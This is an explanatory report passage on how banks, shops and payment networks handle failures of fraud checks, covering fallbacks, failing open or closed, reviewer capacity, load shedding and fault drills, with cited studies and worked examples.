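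A weaker fallback method usually creates more work for people. When Deng replaced boosted trees with logistic regression, a much simpler model, the share of IEEE-CIS payments that software could approve fell from 84.4% to 35.6%, so the share left for manual decision or blocking rose about fourfold. A bank that sized its review team for the main model would have too few reviewers when it switched to the fallback.

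*Avoiding fallback in distributed systems*, published by Amazon's cloud business, AWS, argues against fallbacks because engineers rarely run them and can hardly test them under realistic conditions, so faults stay hidden until the fallback is needed. Around 2001, Amazon's shopping site showed delivery times from caches, and its web servers queried the main database if a cache failed. This worked for months, until all the caches failed at about the same time. The flood of queries locked up the database, which took down the whole website and stopped Amazon's warehouses worldwide. Without the fallback, customers would only have seen pages without delivery times.

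AWS prefers making the main system more reliable to adding a fallback. Where a fallback is essential, it advises running both methods all the time and sometimes using the fallback's answer, so that engineers find its faults during normal operation. A bank could score every payment with both its model and its backup rules, and let the rules decide a small random share. This would take extra computing and let some fraud through every day, but the bank would know how many alerts the rules produce before it had to depend on them.

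The objection doesn't rule out reduced service. AWS's *REL05-BP01 Implement graceful degradation to transform applicable hard dependencies into soft dependencies* recommends designing services that can run without some of their parts, for example by storing customers' changes in a queue while a database is down. A payment check can't avoid fallback altogether, because the shop needs an answer, and approving or refusing every payment is itself a very crude fallback.

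Card payments have long had a large-scale fallback called stand-in processing, in which Visa can approve or decline payments for a bank whose systems are offline. The older version applied fixed rules to all of a bank's cards. Visa (2020) announced a version that uses a neural network to imitate the decisions the bank would have made for each cardholder. It runs on Visa's computers, so a fault at the bank doesn't disable it.

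The published results come from Visa itself. In an internal simulation on payments from late 2019, the network made the same decision as the bank 95% of the time on average. Visa also says that declines could fall by up to 50% in some cases, based on its analysis of one US bank. On its product page, Visa still uses the 2019 simulation to advertise "up to 95%" accuracy, although the page's footnote gives 95% as the average.

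Agreement with the bank is a weak measure of quality. If banks approve 95% of payments, a system that approved everything would also agree with them 95% of the time. A system that always matched the bank would repeat the bank's mistakes too. Fewer declines are good for honest customers, but Visa's announcement has no figure for how much fraud the service let through.

### Failing open or closed

When no substitute is available, the operator has to let unchecked events through or stop them. For a shop, the choice depends on three quantities. Let m be its profit margin, a the share of blocked customers who never return to complete the purchase, and f the share of unscreened sales, by value, that are fraudulent. For each euro of attempted sales,

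cost of failing closed = m × a

cost of failing open = f

Failing open is therefore cheaper when f is below m × a. Suppose, for illustration, that the margin is 2% and 40% of blocked customers never return. On €100,000 of attempted sales, failing closed loses €800 of profit, so the break-even fraud rate is 0.8%. If 0.1% of unscreened sales are fraudulent, failing open loses €100.

The formula leaves out later purchases. If each lost customer would have made nine more purchases of the same size, failing closed would cost ten times as much, and the break-even fraud rate would rise to 8%. The break-even also depends on who pays for fraud. A bank that had to refund victims but earned only 0.2% on each payment would have a break-even of 0.08%. At a fraud rate of 0.1%, the bank should fail closed and the shop should fail open, even in the same outage.

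The fraud rate will rise if criminals notice the gap. They can make more attempts, choose larger amounts and tell others, while the number of honest customers stays about the same. In the shop's case, an eightfold rise in fraud would reach the break-even point. Criminals might overload the check on purpose if they knew it failed open.

Criminals can respond strongly to a public failure, as they did at the British bank TSB. In April 2018, TSB moved five million customers to a new computer system, and many lost access to their accounts. Fraud attempts began to rise on 30 April and peaked on 15 May at about 70 times the usual level, according to Computer Weekly's *Massive increase in fraud attacks on TSB customers during IT meltdown*, which summarises an independent review. Thomas (2018), in *More than 1,300 TSB customers suffer fraud from IT meltdown*, also quotes the chief executive as saying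 that attempts reached 70 times the expected level. But ITV News' *TSB chief Paul Pester admits over 1,000 accounts hit by fraud* (2018) quotes a rise of 70%.

The difference determines whether failing open is cheaper for the shop. A 70% rise would take its fraud rate from 0.1% to 0.17%, and failing open would still be cheaper. A 70-fold rise would take the rate to about 6.5%, eight times the break-even rate. The 70-fold figure has better support because it also appears in the later review. However, TSB's filters had not failed open. Many of the criminals posed as the bank to trick customers into revealing their details, and the attacks took about two weeks to peak. A 20-minute outage might end before many thieves noticed it.

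When its fraud check fails, a shop can limit the risk by approving unchecked purchases only for a short time, and only small ones from known customers. It can hold larger orders for a few hours, because a customer waiting for delivery may not notice the delay. It should also avoid announcing which checks are down.

In access control, the loss from one mistake has no such ceiling. Suppose a company's login check fails for an hour, and blocking all logins would keep 2,000 employees from working at a cost of €40 each, or €80,000 in all. If an intruder could do €20 million of damage, failing open is cheaper only when the chance of admitting one is below 0.4%. The intruder may also create an account during that hour and keep access long after the check is working again, whereas a blocked employee can log in later.

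A system that fails closed, denying access when its checks stop working, needs an emergency login so that the people who repair it can get in. Before Cloudflare's outages, only a handful of people could use its emergency access, and it gave them few tools. Widening that access speeds up repairs but gives attackers more accounts to steal.

### Human review within a fixed capacity

A model can also abstain, leaving uncertain cases to a person. This works only while reviewers have time for them. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) states the condition as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of cases, L the time needed to review one properly, and C the reviewers' total time.

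When reviewers have more cases than time, they may rush instead of leaving some unopened. *Flow-by-Flow* cites research on patent examiners who got fewer hours per application after being promoted. They searched less and granted more patents, and the patents were less likely to be valid. The earlier calculations for the invented bank assumed that reviewers never make mistakes, so they probably understate the damage from a surge.

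Average workload can also be a poor guide to the staff required. In Deng's tests on European card payments, people reviewed 46% of payments on average, but in at least one hour in 20 they had to review all of them.

Zeimarani and colleagues simulated what happens when the team reviewing suspicious transfers is too small. They modelled Pix, Brazil's instant payment system, where a transfer settles in seconds and the bank can't reverse it. In 2025, the official recovery scheme returned only 9% of the money in accepted fraud claims. A bank may hold a suspicious transfer for 30 minutes by day or 60 minutes at night. The transfer goes through if no reviewer has decided by then, so an overloaded team may miss fraud it would otherwise have stopped.

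A simulation compared two rules for using reviewers. The fixed rule sends transfers that score above one threshold to a reviewer and blocks those that score above a higher one. The queue-aware rule raises the review threshold as the queue grows. The simulated victims lost 78.5% of the money at stake when the banks did nothing.

| Team | Rule | Alerts that expired unreviewed | Money stopped before it left the victim's account | Money lost |
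|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six reviewers, shifts matched to traffic | Fixed | 2% | 57% | 12% |
| Six reviewers, shifts matched to traffic | Queue-aware | 1% | 52% | 22% |
| Six reviewers, hours spread evenly | Fixed | 52% | 36% | 27% |
| Six reviewers, hours spread evenly | Queue-aware | 3% | 45% | 27% |
| Three reviewers, shifts matched to traffic | Fixed | 77% | 24% | 32% |
| Three reviewers, shifts matched to traffic | Queue-aware | 12% | 40% | 31% |

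With a full team, the fixed rule did better than the queue-aware rule because it blocked the most suspicious transfers without using any review time. Halving the team removed that advantage. An exploratory run with four reviewers suggested that the queue-aware rule might do better in that case, but ten new runs didn't confirm it.

Matching shifts to traffic was the cheapest improvement. It cut the fixed rule's expired alerts from 52% to 2% without adding any hours.

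With three reviewers, losses were almost the same under both rules, even though the queue-aware rule stopped far more money before it left victims' accounts. The fixed rule made up the difference by catching later transfers between the criminals' own accounts. The simulation applied each rule at every bank in the country, so a single bank couldn't count on those later transfers being caught.

The payments are simulated, and the researchers had to assume how fast and how accurately reviewers work. They also say their scoring model is probably too good, so real losses would be higher. They varied the team size, the quality of the model and the amount of fraud one at a time, so the results don't show what happens when a small team, a worse model and a wave of fraud coincide.

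### Which reviewer gets which case

A bank can also get more from the same team by matching cases to people. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) points out that even an analyst who is better than everyone else at every kind of case should receive only the hardest ones. Sending them everything would fill their day with cases that colleagues could handle.

*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) turned this into a working method. One model uses past decisions to estimate how likely each reviewer is to judge a case correctly. A second program then assigns a batch of cases to minimise the expected cost of errors without exceeding any reviewer's quota.

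A test of the method used fraud alerts from artificial bank account applications, with nine simulated analysts and a model each handling about a tenth of the cases. The average cost of errors was about 8.4% lower than with an earlier way of assigning cases. The method was clearly better in five of six scenarios, but in the sixth it did no better than assigning cases at random.

The result is promising, but it comes from simulated analysts whose mistakes followed a formula. Real analysts get tired, learn from each other and may resent a stream of difficult cases. Alves and colleagues, most of whom work for the fraud-detection company Feedzai, warn that the best analyst's record would look worse because that analyst would get harder cases. They suggest giving every analyst some random cases so that their records can be compared fairly.

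They also argue against training a model only on the cases it is supposed to decide. Such a model may do badly on the cases meant for people, which it also has to decide when reviewers are absent. *FiFAR* (2023), a related fraud dataset, includes absent reviewers and unequal daily quotas, so researchers can test a method of assigning cases with half the team away.

### Refusing the least important work

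When computers are the bottleneck, load shedding lets the operator choose which checks to skip. In the earlier queueing example, the bank caught 35% of fraud at 95 payments a second, because its server could reliably score only about 54 a second in time and the bank let payments through unchecked when their scores were late.

Suppose the bank instead skips the check for 41 of those 95 payments, choosing small purchases at shops the cardholder has used before. If these contain 5% of the fraud by value, the bank still catches about 85% of it. The gain comes from choosing which payments go unchecked instead of leaving it to chance. The bank has to make this choice very quickly, so it should use only facts already in the request or in memory.

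Thieves who learn that small payments skip the model will make small purchases. The bank can limit this by counting the small payments on each card and sending every third one to the model, and by checking a random few of the rest.

The AWS guidance lists related practices, such as limiting queues, refusing work early and preparing emergency switches, but gives no measurements. Retry budgets and session suspension worked in the overload experiments on language-model servers, which supports shedding load in general. Those experiments didn't measure the benefit of ranking fraud checks by importance, so the argument for ranking is still based on arithmetic like the example above.

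### Drills that combine faults

Chaos engineering means deliberately breaking parts of a system to see whether the rest keeps working. It is particularly useful for code that runs only in emergencies. Pandey and Singh note that engineers usually test retry policies and rate limits under normal conditions, though these matter most when a supplier is already failing. They cite a study of more than 3,000 bugs in cloud software, in which faulty error handling caused most of the catastrophic failures.

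A service can pass tests of one fault at a time and still fail when several faults occur together. Suppose the invented bank requires its service to catch at least 45% of fraud in any plausible crisis. The service would pass separate drills with doubled traffic, doubled false alarms and a new fraud method, but it would catch only 18% of fraud if all three happened at once.

A combined drill could use a copy of the live system. Engineers replay the busiest day of the past year at double speed, add a kind of fraud the model has never seen, and corrupt one of the data feeds. Halfway through, they switch the model off so that the backup rules take over. The organisers release the fraud labels as slowly as they would arrive in real life. They record the fraud caught, the honest customers blocked, and how long the team takes to notice each problem. They must keep the altered payments out of the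 training data, or the drill will damage the next model.

Five possible faults give 32 combinations, too many to rehearse with people. Engineers can test most of them automatically and save the rehearsals for faults that are likely to occur together, such as a holiday rush, unusual purchases and a wave of card testing.

*LLM-Powered Fully Automated Chaos Engineering* (Kikuta, Ikeuchi and Tajri, 2025) explains that existing tools can carry out a prepared experiment, but people still have to design it and improve the system afterwards, which takes a lot of work and knowledge of several fields. The researchers built a system that uses language models for the whole process and tried it on two cloud applications. Such tools could make drills cheaper, but a fraud drill also needs someone who knows what criminals might try next.

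Researchers have begun to build similar tests for AI agents. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) measures whether an agent gives consistent results, copes with changed inputs and withstands injected faults. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) bases its faults on incidents in 1,774 public software projects, and makes some of the faults permanent and others brief or intermittent. The paper describes the test as a stress test, not a certification, because public bug reports don't represent all faults.

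There is little evidence that drills reduce harm. RAND's *Misuse-Resilience Testing* recommends simulated incidents and gradual releases, but it draws largely on companies that sell testing tools or services and reports no measured benefit. A fair measurement would have to compare similar firms with and without drills, over enough years for serious failures to occur.

### Room for surprises

Every measure so far depends on someone having anticipated the failure. David Woods and Erik Hollnagel, two founders of resilience engineering, have long argued that anticipation isn't enough. Their field studies how people keep hospitals, aircraft and power stations working when conditions don't match the plan. Woods uses the term "graceful extensibility" for a system's ability to stretch when a surprise takes it past its design limits. Hollnagel contrasts work as managers imagine it, in written procedures,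 with work as people do it, which includes many small adjustments that no procedure mentions.

A planned fallback can fail when something else goes wrong at the same time, so a service also needs staff who know it well and can act without asking permission. An airport may keep whiteboards ready in case its departure screens fail, but if fog has also moved half the flights to other gates, the whiteboards will soon be wrong and passengers will depend on staff who know the building. In a fraud team, the equivalent is an analyst who notices that five victims mention the same delivery company and has the authority to block payments to it that afternoon, before anyone has retrained a model.

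This capacity is hard to measure, and most of the evidence for it comes from case studies of accidents and near misses. It can't replace prepared fallbacks, because no analyst can improvise a million decisions a day. But it depends on conditions that a bank can provide, such as spare time, access to tools during an outage, and permission to depart from the procedure.

Reviewers' spare time is the easiest of these to lose. A manager at the invented bank could cut the review team by 9% and see no change in the fraud caught on a calm day, but nobody would have time to look into the five victims' cases.
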